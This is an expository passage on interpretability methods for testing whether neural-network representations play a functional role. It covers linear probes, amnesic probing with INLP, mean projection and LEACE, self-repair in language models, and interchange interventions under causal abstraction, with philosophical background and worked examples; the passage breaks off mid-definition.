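# Causal abstraction, interchange interventions and amnesic probing as tests of a representation's functional role

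## What it means for a direction to have a functional role

Amnesic probing, interchange interventions and causal abstraction test whether a neural network uses information that its internal states carry. All three involve changing those states while the network runs and observing the effect on its output. Amnesic probing deletes the information, while an interchange intervention replaces it with the value it would have taken on a different input. Causal abstraction compares the results of many such replacements with the predictions of a small causal model, such as a short algorithm, proposed as a description of what the network computes. Most of the work concerns language models and belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. It also bears on an older question in the philosophy of mind about what an internal state must do to count as standing for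 something.

### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, does some arithmetic on it and passes a new list to the next layer. In a language model, the input is text cut into word-sized pieces, and every layer computes a list for each position in the text. An activation is the list that one layer computes at one position for a particular input. The arithmetic also depends on the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. These stay fixed after training, while the network computes new activations for every input.

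An activation with a thousand entries is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction is a unit vector (a vector of length one) in that space. The activation's component along a direction is a single number, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It measures how far the activation lies along that direction, just as one can measure how far south-west a town lies on a map. That distance may predict the town's weather better than its east-west or north-south position alone. Similarly, an activation's component along a direction may track some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If so, the direction is a candidate vehicle for that property, where a vehicle is whatever part of the network carries a variable. Sets of neurons and larger subspaces can also be vehicles.

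Researchers usually look for such a direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. They run a few thousand sentences through the network, save the activations, label each sentence "singular" or "plural", and train the probe on the labeled activations. Then they test it on new sentences. A linear probe for a property with two values consists of one direction and a threshold along it.

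If a probe can identify grammatical number from a network's activations 98 per cent of the time, the activations carry information about number. But the probe is not part of the network, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, someone might work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but that would hardly show that the pond represents the word.

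In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish several properties that people often conflate when they use the word "representation". A state can carry information, the information can be relevant to the system's goals, it can be in a format that later stages are able to read, and later stages can actually use it. The signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, and the animal needs that information, but a linear readout can recover it only after much further processing. A state can also be relevant and easy to decode without later stages using it. A successful linear probe is therefore evidence that information is present in an accessible format, but not that anything downstream depends on it.

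The gap matters more when a model is fine-tuned. Developers typically train a language model on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples chosen to give it a particular skill or manner. This changes the weights, so it can change any activation and how later layers use it. A researcher can run the same probe on checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after fine-tuning. Even if the probe works on both, later layers may use the activations differently.

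### Functional role

An idle state and a working one differ in functional role. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a state's functional role as its upstream causes and downstream effects. For a direction, the role is what typically makes the component along it high or low, and how that component's value affects later computation and the output. Geiger and colleagues trace the idea to philosophers who disagree about much else, and some of their disagreements affect what an experiment can measure.

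*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) ties function to explanation. On this account, the heart's function is to pump because its pumping helps explain how the circulatory system can transport food, oxygen and wastes. The heart also makes a noise, but that isn't its function, because no explanation worth having appeals to it. A function is therefore always relative to some capacity of the containing system and to some analysis of that capacity. For example, a direction might have a function in a network's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects but none in its ability to add.

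An item's function in this sense does not depend on how the item came to be there. Cummins imagines a stone fragment that fell by accident onto a mosaic in a ruined building. Local people have used it to tell the time for centuries, so it functions as the pointer of a sundial.

In Fred Dretske's theory, what an internal state represents depends on its history. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) explains that a state indicates a condition when it occurs only if the condition holds, and comes to represent that condition when learning recruits it to cause some output because of what it indicates. Dretske uses a thermostat as a model. A fall in temperature triggers the heater, but the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because someone wired it that way. In an animal, learning makes the connection. Nicholas Shea likewise requires internal states that stand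 in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes, in the service of some task. Frances Egan points out that Shea's notion of a stabilised function also refers to historical facts.

Ludwig finds the appeal to history implausible because, if we became convinced that someone had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still be willing to explain their actions by their reasons. Whether or not Ludwig is right about people, experiments on a network examine only its present state. Two networks with the same architecture and weights will respond identically to every manipulation, even if different training produced them. The experiments therefore measure something close to functional role as Cummins understands it. Finding out what training recruited a direction for also requires examining the training.

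Ludwig's other complaint, that a belief has no fixed behavioural effect, applies directly to networks. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may strike you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Similarly, the effect of a component of an activation should depend on the rest of the activation and on everything else that the later layers receive. A functional role is a pattern of effects across many contexts, and a single experiment samples that pattern in one context.

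A description of a functional role is also selective, because it includes only some of a thing's causes and effects. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, gives the example of herring. Herring affect what they eat and what eats them, but their culinary role includes only the causes and effects that have to do with human dining. Block is interested in conceptual role, which includes only the causes and effects that mediate inference, decision and the like. He says the crucial question for conceptual role semantics is what counts as the *same* role, and he suspects that roles are similar by degrees rather than simply the same or different.

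*Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) states the strong thesis that a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's cognitive life. Gilbert Harman's version counts interactions with objects in the world as part of that role. In his 1986 paper, Block prefers a weaker view, on which role doesn't extend beyond the body and fixes only one component of meaning, while a second component concerns what the representation refers to. The standard illustration is a duplicate of you on a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. You and your duplicate each have a state with the same internal role, and both of you would jump into the nearest pool if your clothes caught fire. On the weaker view, your words still refer to different liquids.

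The weaker thesis is the safer one to assume for experiments on networks, because they manipulate only what lies between a network's input and its output. Evidence that two states play the same role there is evidence about one of the things that determine what they mean. It shows that they mean the same thing only if a purely internal version of the strong thesis is true, and neither Block nor Harman holds that version.

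### From causes to experiments

On Block's account, a state's functional role includes the effects the state would have had if stimuli or other states had been different. Watching a network run can't reveal those effects, so one has to intervene on it.

This idea rests on interventionism, a philosophical account of causation that Millière and Buckner take from James Woodward. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. Causation is asymmetric, so if X causes Y, forcing Y to a new value does not change X.

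For example, suppose the component along some direction is high whenever the subject of a sentence is plural, and the network writes a plural verb whenever the subject is plural. The component and the verb would be correlated even if the later layers ignored the component, since both depend on the subject. To test whether the network uses this information, we can keep a sentence with a plural subject unchanged, set the component to a value typical of singular subjects, and run the later layers. If the verb becomes singular, the component affected it. We can also test the upstream side of the role by changing the subject of the sentence and checking whether the component changes.

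A direction may have a functional role even if changing it has no effect, because a second vehicle may be supplying the same information. Cummins remarks that a person's left kidney is not normally necessary for clean blood, since the right one can do the job, yet removing waste is still the left kidney's function. Woodward's clause about keeping everything else fixed deals with this problem in principle, because it requires the experimenter to hold the second vehicle fixed too, but in practice the experimenter must first know that the second vehicle exists.

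Neuroscientists use the same idea of cause when they silence a brain area or activate chosen neurons with light. Such experiments are far easier in artificial networks, where an experimenter can record every activation, overwrite any of them and rerun the computation exactly. Geiger and colleagues observe that the only limit is the amount of computation the tools require.

### Harding's three criteria

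Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these philosophical ideas into conditions that an experimenter can check. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform a task, and if an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. In one of Harding's examples, BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words, receives "The man with the children … at us" with the verb blanked out and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". The hypothesis is that BERT represents "man" as singular.

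*Information* asks for a successful probe. Harding justifies this with a little information theory. Write Z for the label (singular or plural) and h for the activation. The information that h carries about Z is the amount by which learning h reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of the label, or the uncertainty about it before the activation is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss L (its cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes) is never less than H(Z | h), so the activation carries at least H(Z) − L of information about the label. If half the subjects are singular, H(Z) is one bit, and an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences is evidence that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits about number. A high loss doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better probe might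 find it.

*Use* requires an intervention on the activation that makes number harder to read and leaves everything else unchanged. Nobody knows how BERT's later layers decode number, if they do, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention has to make every successful probe that is a plausible proxy for the later layers more uncertain about number, and Harding suggests considering only small, linear probes. To check that the intervention leaves other properties alone, probes for those properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. One activation carries many properties, so an intervention aimed at number might also scramble the information about which words depend on which, and BERT might then get the verb wrong for that reason alone.

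Even with a clean intervention, worse performance is evidence that the model used a property only if the errors are the kind that losing that property would cause. In an example Harding takes from a referee, a model assigns 99 per cent probability to "is" and 1 per cent to "are" after "the man with the children". If the model used grammatical number, removing number should leave the probabilities near 50–50. If it instead switched to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", it would do worse at the task but still get the number right, so the result would not be evidence that it had used number. Performance should not get worse on inputs where number is irrelevant. If it does, Harding takes this as a sign that the intervention has disturbed some other property.

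The *misrepresentation* criterion is needed because we want to explain failures as well as successes, and information alone cannot explain failures. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, yet the wearer's visual states carry exactly as much information about location as anyone else's. If BERT had preferred "wave", one explanation would be that the nearby word "children" made the activation represent the subject as plural. Harding's test is to push the activation towards the true label, singular, without altering its other properties. If "waves" then becomes more likely, the activation had misrepresented the subject. An activation that carried no information about the subject's number would not misrepresent it.

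Real experiments will only approximate this, because nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding therefore treats support for a claim about representation as a matter of degree.

### Yetman's objection

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) agrees with much of this but would drop the reference to a task and the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. Yetman instead requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and that the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

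The argument against tying claims about representation to particular tasks is that it makes them too narrow. A map of Toronto helps explain how I get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how I get between any other two points in the city. A map described only as a map for the journey to the Eaton Centre would explain much less.

Yetman argues that a representation's accuracy doesn't determine whether using it succeeds. A driver with an accurate map will reliably get lost if they line up the compass rose backwards, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about everything else. How well a representation works depends on the algorithm that uses it, so Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own.

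Harding can answer most of these objections. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and expressly declines to call them necessary and sufficient conditions. A task is a set of inputs with a measure of how good the outputs are, and the set can be large, such as every journey in Toronto. Experiments always run on particular inputs, so naming the task shows how far the evidence extends. Harding also says that an incorrect representation leads later processing to treat an input as having a label it lacks, and that this typically, but not always, makes performance worse. The account therefore allows for the highway driver, whose performance doesn't get worse on the highways.

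A driver who follows a backwards map turns the wrong way every time, so taking the map away improves the journeys, because even guessing works better. Anyone who accepted only a drop in performance as a sign of use would wrongly conclude that the driver had been ignoring the map. A better test is whether the output changes in the way we would expect from the property, whether performance rises or falls. This is a small amendment to Harding's criterion, but it matters because fine-tuning is the sort of process that might cause a similar reversal in a model.

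### What fine-tuning can change

A probe that works on both checkpoints shows that a concept is still readable after fine-tuning, but not whether the network carries it in the same place or whether it plays the same role there. Fine-tuning can change any of these three properties without changing the others.

If we fine-tuned the agreement model to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, grammatical number might remain fully readable along the same direction without affecting the classification. The direction would then have no functional role in the new task, but it might keep its role in the old one if the model can still fill in verbs. This is a good reason to define functional role relative to a task, as Harding does, and to test more than one task, as Yetman does.

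Fine-tuning might also move the information about grammatical number to a new direction, with the later layers adjusting so that verbs still agree with their subjects as before. The old probe would then fail, but a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model would succeed. Changing the component along the new probe's direction would have the same effect that changing the component along the old direction had before fine-tuning.

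The readable direction might also stay the same while its effect reverses. If the model is fine-tuned on text in which singular subjects take plural verbs and plural subjects take singular ones, the later layers could learn to produce the opposite verb form from the same component. Both the old probe and a new one would still decode the subject's number accurately, so neither would detect the change. Finally, the network could come to encode the concept nonlinearly, so that linear probes can no longer decode it, even though the later layers still do and the verbs still depend on it.

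Retraining a probe shows whether the concept is still readable, and comparing the old and new directions gives a first indication of whether it has moved. Testing what the concept does requires intervening on both checkpoints. The choice of where to intervene matters because a researcher who changes only the old direction and sees no effect cannot tell whether the network has stopped using number or now represents it somewhere else.

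## Removing information: amnesic probing

If a network uses a property to do a task, deleting that property from its activations should make it worse at the task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) built a test on this idea in *Amnesic Probing*. Their method comes close to the intervention that Harding's use criterion requires, which makes a property unreadable and leaves everything else unchanged. It is fairly easy to make a property unreadable, at least to linear probes, but much harder to do so without changing anything else.

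### Deleting a direction

Elazar and colleagues deleted properties by iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It starts by training a linear probe for the property. If the property has two values, the probe has a single direction w, and subtracting an activation h's component along w gives

h′ = h − (h · w)w

The formula projects activations onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors with no component along w. The probe therefore gives the same answer for every edited activation.

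A different linear probe may still succeed, because many directions can carry part of the same information. INLP therefore trains a new probe on the edited activations, removes its direction, and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped when the latest probe's accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common label. For a property with many values, a probe has one direction per value, and each round removes all of these directions.

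Suppose a network's activations have only two entries, and we record them for four sentences that differ in the subject's number and the verb's tense. A probe for number has the direction w = (0.6, 0.8).

| Sentence | Activation h | h · w | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural, present | (3, −1) | 1 | (2.4, −1.8) |
| plural, past | (1, 3) | 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| singular, present | (−1, −3) | −3 | (0.8, −0.6) |
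| singular, past | (−3, 1) | −1 | (−2.4, 1.8) |

The component along w is positive for both plurals and negative for both singulars, so the probe classifies all four sentences correctly. After INLP deletes this component, the four points lie on one line, at 3, −1, 1 and −3 along the direction (0.8, −0.6). A new probe with its threshold at 2 still gets three of the four right, so INLP deletes this direction too in a second round. The present-tense sentences were at 3 and 1 on that line and the past-tense ones at −1 and −3, so the second round deletes tense along with number. If the network needed only tense, it would now fail, and we might wrongly conclude that it had been using number.

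### The BERT experiments

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT on word prediction. In their main experiment they edited the activations of its last layer, which feed directly into the word-prediction step. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and before any deletion its predictions were right 94 per cent of the time. They deleted six properties in turn: the word's dependency label (its grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence), its part of speech in a fine classification and in a coarse one, the kind of name it belonged to, if any, whether a phrase started there, and whether one ended there.

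Elazar and colleagues added two controls. Deleting any large set of directions does some damage, so the information control deletes the same number of random directions. If this lowers accuracy as much, the experiment provides no evidence that the model used the property. The selectivity control restores the deleted property by attaching a short vector for the correct label to each edited activation and training the output step to use it. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to account for the damage.

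| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before (%) | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) | After restoring the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
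| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much the model relied on a property. A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer, yet deleting this information made word prediction very slightly better. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase-start result alone shows that a model may not use information that a probe can detect.

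The evidence that BERT uses a property is strongest for coarse part of speech, where random deletion did little damage and restoring the label recovered all the lost accuracy. It is weakest for dependency labels, where the procedure deleted 738 directions from activations with only 768 entries, and restoring the label brought accuracy back only to 74 per cent. Elazar and colleagues accept that this deletion must have removed unrelated information too.

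Harding would also want the errors to be of the kind that losing the property would cause, and here they were. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words to be predicted and deleted coarse part of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34. This makes sense, since knowing that a word is a determiner almost settles which word it is, whereas a noun could be any of thousands. BERT also began to predict content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after it.

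### Mean projection and LEACE

INLP often needs many rounds because its probe, a support vector machine, finds the widest gap between two classes and so depends mainly on the activations nearest the boundary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection, which averages all the activations in each class and deletes the direction from one average to the other. In their experiments on gender in word vectors, one such deletion had the same effect as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. However, a few extreme activations can pull an average away from the bulk of its class.

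In the four-sentence example, the average plural activation is (2, 1) and the average singular activation is (−2, −1). Deleting the direction of (2, 1) sends both present-tense sentences to (1, −2) and both past-tense sentences to (−1, 2). This removes all information about number but keeps the information about tense.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why this works by proving that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average output for a class equals its output for the class's average activation, so if these averages are equal, the probe's average output is the same for every class. Under the usual (convex) measures of error, any scatter around that average only makes the predictions worse. The class averages are equal exactly when no entry of the activation covaries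 with the label.

Many edits satisfy this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance they move:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W whitens the activations, rescaling and rotating the space until they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a property with two values, P picks out at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. The four activations in the example already vary equally in every direction, so LEACE and mean projection make the same edit. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the two methods edit them differently.

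The conclusion can depend on the method used to remove the information. When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with part-of-speech tags, INLP removed 360 dimensions and a probe could still do better than guessing afterward, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The deletion did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran the full test, with both controls, on three of the original six properties. The table gives word accuracy after each deletion and, in brackets, after deleting the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any deletion was again 94 per cent.

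| Property | INLP (random) | Mean projection (random) | LEACE (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, deleting random directions hurt performance more than INLP did, so INLP failed the information control. Mean projection and LEACE passed it for all three. They also did better on the selectivity control, where restoring dependency labels brought accuracy back to about 97 per cent after either method, compared with 87 per cent after INLP.

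The failures are weak evidence about whether BERT uses these properties. INLP deleted 779 directions for dependency labels, and 779 random directions cover all 768 dimensions of the space, so the random control erased everything in the activations. INLP's own directions overlap, so deleting them removes less. In a parallel run with hidden words, 900 of them removed only 440 dimensions. Deleting this much makes the comparison with the control uninformative. Mean projection and LEACE deleted only 12 to 45 directions. Deleting that many random directions did almost no harm, so the effect of removing the property was easy to distinguish.

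The newer methods also produce smaller drops in accuracy. Deleting coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points in the original experiment, by 21 when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated it with INLP, by 7 with mean projection and by 4 with LEACE. The size of a drop is therefore a poor measure of how much a network relies on a property. The comparison covers one model and reports single runs, and it leaves out the phrase boundaries because the data were no longer available.

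### What a drop in performance shows

A drop that remains after both controls is good evidence that the model's performance on this task depends on linearly readable information at this place in the network, but it does not show how the model uses that information. Deleting grammatical number would hurt a model that had learned to make verbs agree with their subjects just as much as one that had learned to make them disagree. To tell the two models apart, one has to change the number instead of deleting it, as interchange interventions do.

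A drop in performance can also come from other information lost with the target, because probes pick up whatever helps them predict the label. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, built a setup as favourable as possible to learning the concept alone, and the probe still gave weight to other features.

Better erasure methods don't remove this problem. Suppose that our sentences tend to be longer when the subject is plural, and that some direction tracks sentence length. The component along that direction then covaries with number, so LEACE has to change it, because erasing number requires zero covariance. If the model needed sentence length, its performance would drop. The information control wouldn't reveal this, since random directions are unlikely to carry much information about length. The selectivity control might, because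 restoring number does not restore length. But that control retrains the output step, which may learn to make up for the loss.

Harding's more direct check is to run probes for other properties on the edited activations. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls a deletion selective if it passes this check, and complete if a probe can no longer detect the target property at all. The check covers only labeled properties, but it would have caught the loss of tense in the example. Balancing the sentences so that length and number are unrelated also helps.

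### When performance does not drop

The simplest reason for a misleading null result is that the information is still there after the deletion. Many researchers delete only the direction of a single probe. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows the problem with a two-entry activation. Suppose the network writes the same value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. If the later layers use the first entry, task performance collapses, and if they use the second, it doesn't change. Neither result shows whether the network needs y. Mean projection would delete both copies, because the class averages differ along (1, 1).

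Jiang found that deleting a probe's direction can leave the information in place. In a small model that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the deletion reduced task accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe trained on the edited activations still recovered the depth perfectly. In a pretrained model fine-tuned to track whether a string had an odd or even number of ones, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy by only 0.02 per cent. When INLP then removed the information fully, the model lost almost all its accuracy. In two pretrained models, full deletion reduced relative accuracy by 71 and 89 per cent, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by under 3 per cent. Training one new probe after the deletion takes little compute and can catch this error.

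Information can also survive in a form that linear probes miss. After Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 100 to 49 per cent, but a small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still reached 85 per cent. The researchers also point out that a property can be unreadable across a whole dataset but readable within part of it, such as gender among nurses. The later layers of a language model are not linear, so they may be able to use the remaining information.

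Later layers may also rebuild the deleted information. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar recovery in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Deleting the direction that marked memorised text at one layer cut the probe's signal from 0.643 to 0.161, but the signal partly came back two layers later, and the model still reproduced the text. The paper concludes that the direction a probe reads is separate from the directions that cause the model to reproduce the text, but the result could also be explained by later layers rebuilding the deleted information.

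One remedy is to delete the property at every layer. Belrose and colleagues did this with LEACE, starting at the first layer and fitting each deletion to activations that the earlier deletions had changed. In Meta's language model LLaMA 7B, removing part of speech this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions left it at 0.69. Rebuilding by later layers can't explain the null result for phrase boundaries in BERT, because that deletion was at the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries earlier, and deleting them from the middle layers reduced accuracy a little when the words were hidden.

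### The Hydra effect

Even if a network never rebuilds the missing information, other parts can make up for the removal's effect on the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They disabled the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, one at a time by replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts.

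They compared two measures of a layer's importance, both based on the logit of the model's preferred next word, which is the score the model gives that word before converting scores to probabilities. The layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is disabled and the later layers run on the altered activations. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because disabling a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

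The later layers compensated in two ways. In some cases another attention layer contributed more than before. When the researchers disabled layer 18, for example, layer 20 made up for much of its lost contribution. Some late layers that normally lower the leading word's logit also lowered it less once it had dropped. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in compensation. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables components during training, so dropout can't explain the effect.

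Disabling a whole layer removes far more than one property, but later work found that models also compensate for the loss of smaller parts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled single attention heads, the units of an attention layer, on ordinary text in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. The amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's own contribution. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Removing a head's output usually makes the activation smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left.

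It is tempting to picture these responses as backups that switch on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are mostly ordinary opposition. They worked with four models that judged statements true or false, and varied the signal in one or two important neurons from its normal value (λ = 1), through no signal (λ = 0), to the value for a statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). A backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. They found instead that a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

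E(λ) = own + γλ

When γ is negative, the component counteracts the signal in normal operation, and removing the signal also removes this effect. The researchers tested 81 later components. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, and negative in 52 of those. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between. The researchers chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

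*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that opposition is a normal part of how these models work. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added, even with nothing disabled. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, but researchers have found compensation there too, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't fully explain compensation.

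On either account, a small drop can understate how much the deleted part contributed. One way to check is to make a second deletion while keeping the first in place. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for whole components, disabling the main ones and then looking for others that have become important. The same approach works for directions. If deleting one direction has no effect, deleting it together with a suspected copy may show that the network needed one of the two.

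## Swapping activations: interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention changes a property's value instead of deleting it. We run the network on one input, the base, and overwrite some of its activations with the values they take on another input, the source. If those activations carry a particular variable, the network should behave as if that variable had its source value and everything else had its base value. To predict that behaviour, we need a small model of the computation. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a model accurately describes a network.

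### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. Input variables don't depend on other variables, so we set their values ourselves. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, we can run the model by computing its variables in order from the inputs to the output.

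A neural network is a causal model in this sense. Its variables are its units (the individual entries of its activations), and its mechanisms are the arithmetic that computes them. A short algorithm or a logic circuit is a causal model too, so we can describe a network and a hypothesis about it in the same terms.

A hard intervention replaces the mechanisms of one or more variables with constants, so their values no longer depend on the input. The variables that depend on them respond as usual. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constants come from another run of the same model. The definition in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) allows several such runs, each supplying the values of different variables. Many researchers call interchange interventions "activation patching", although some also use that name for deletions.

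### The "same relation?" network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the same relation, sameness or difference, holds within both. The answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling face and a frowning one. Psychologists have used the task to test for abstract thought. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not managed to.

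The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. If the objects are x1, x2, x3 and x4, each coded as 0 or 1, the high-level model is

B1 = 1 if x1 = x2, and 0 otherwise

B2 = 1 if x3 = x4, and 0 otherwise

C = 1 ("yes") if B1 = B2, and 0 ("no") otherwise

Geiger and colleagues also wrote down the weights of a small neural network that does the task. Its first layer has four units:

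h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)

h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

At most one of h1 and h2 is above zero, so their sum, a, is the distance between x1 and x2. Likewise, b = h3 + h4 is the distance between x3 and x4. A second layer computes max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b, and the output unit combines these into

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The network's answer is "yes" when y = 0 and "no" otherwise.

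| First pair | Second pair | a | b | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

With inputs of 0 and 1, |a − b| alone would give the right answers. The subtracted term matters when the objects have other codes. If a = 2 and b = 5, both pairs differ and the answer should be yes, but |a − b| is 3. Subtracting 0.99 × 7 brings the total below zero, so y = 0.

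The network gives the same answers as the algorithm on all 16 inputs, but so would a table listing those answers. If the network follows the algorithm, as hypothesized, its internal units h1 and h2 together carry B1, and h3 and h4 together carry B2.

### A swap, step by step

The base input is (0, 0, 1, 1). The two values in each pair match, so all four first-layer units are 0, y = 0 and the answer is yes. The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0). The values in its first pair differ, so its first-layer units are (1, 0, 0, 0).

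Now run the network on the base again, but set h1 and h2 to their source values, 1 and 0. The other two units keep their base values of 0. This makes a = 1 and b = 0, so

y = max(0, 1 − 0.99) = 0.01

and the answer flips to no.

The same swap in the high-level model sets B1 to its source value, 0, while B2 keeps its base value, 1. The two values differ, so C = 0 and the predicted answer is also "no".

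The source's own answer was also no, so the result also fits a rival hypothesis that h1 and h2 carry the final answer and the swap copied it over. A better source is (1, 0, 0, 1), where the values within each pair differ and the network's answer is yes. Swapping its h1 and h2 into the same base again gives a = 1, b = 0 and the answer no. The base and the source each get a yes on their own, so the swap should give a yes if h1 and h2 carry the answer, and a no if they carry the relation within the first pair.

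### Constructive abstraction

To say that the algorithm describes the network, we need an alignment map between them. The map assigns each high-level variable a group of network units. The groups can't overlap, and some units may belong to none. For each group, the map also has a function that translates the units' values into a value of the corresponding variable.

In the example, the inputs correspond one to one. Units h1 and h2 form the group for B1, which is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Units h3 and h4 form the group for B2 in the same way. The output y translates to "yes" if it is 0. The second layer's units belong to no group.

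The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the two match under every intervention that the map can translate:

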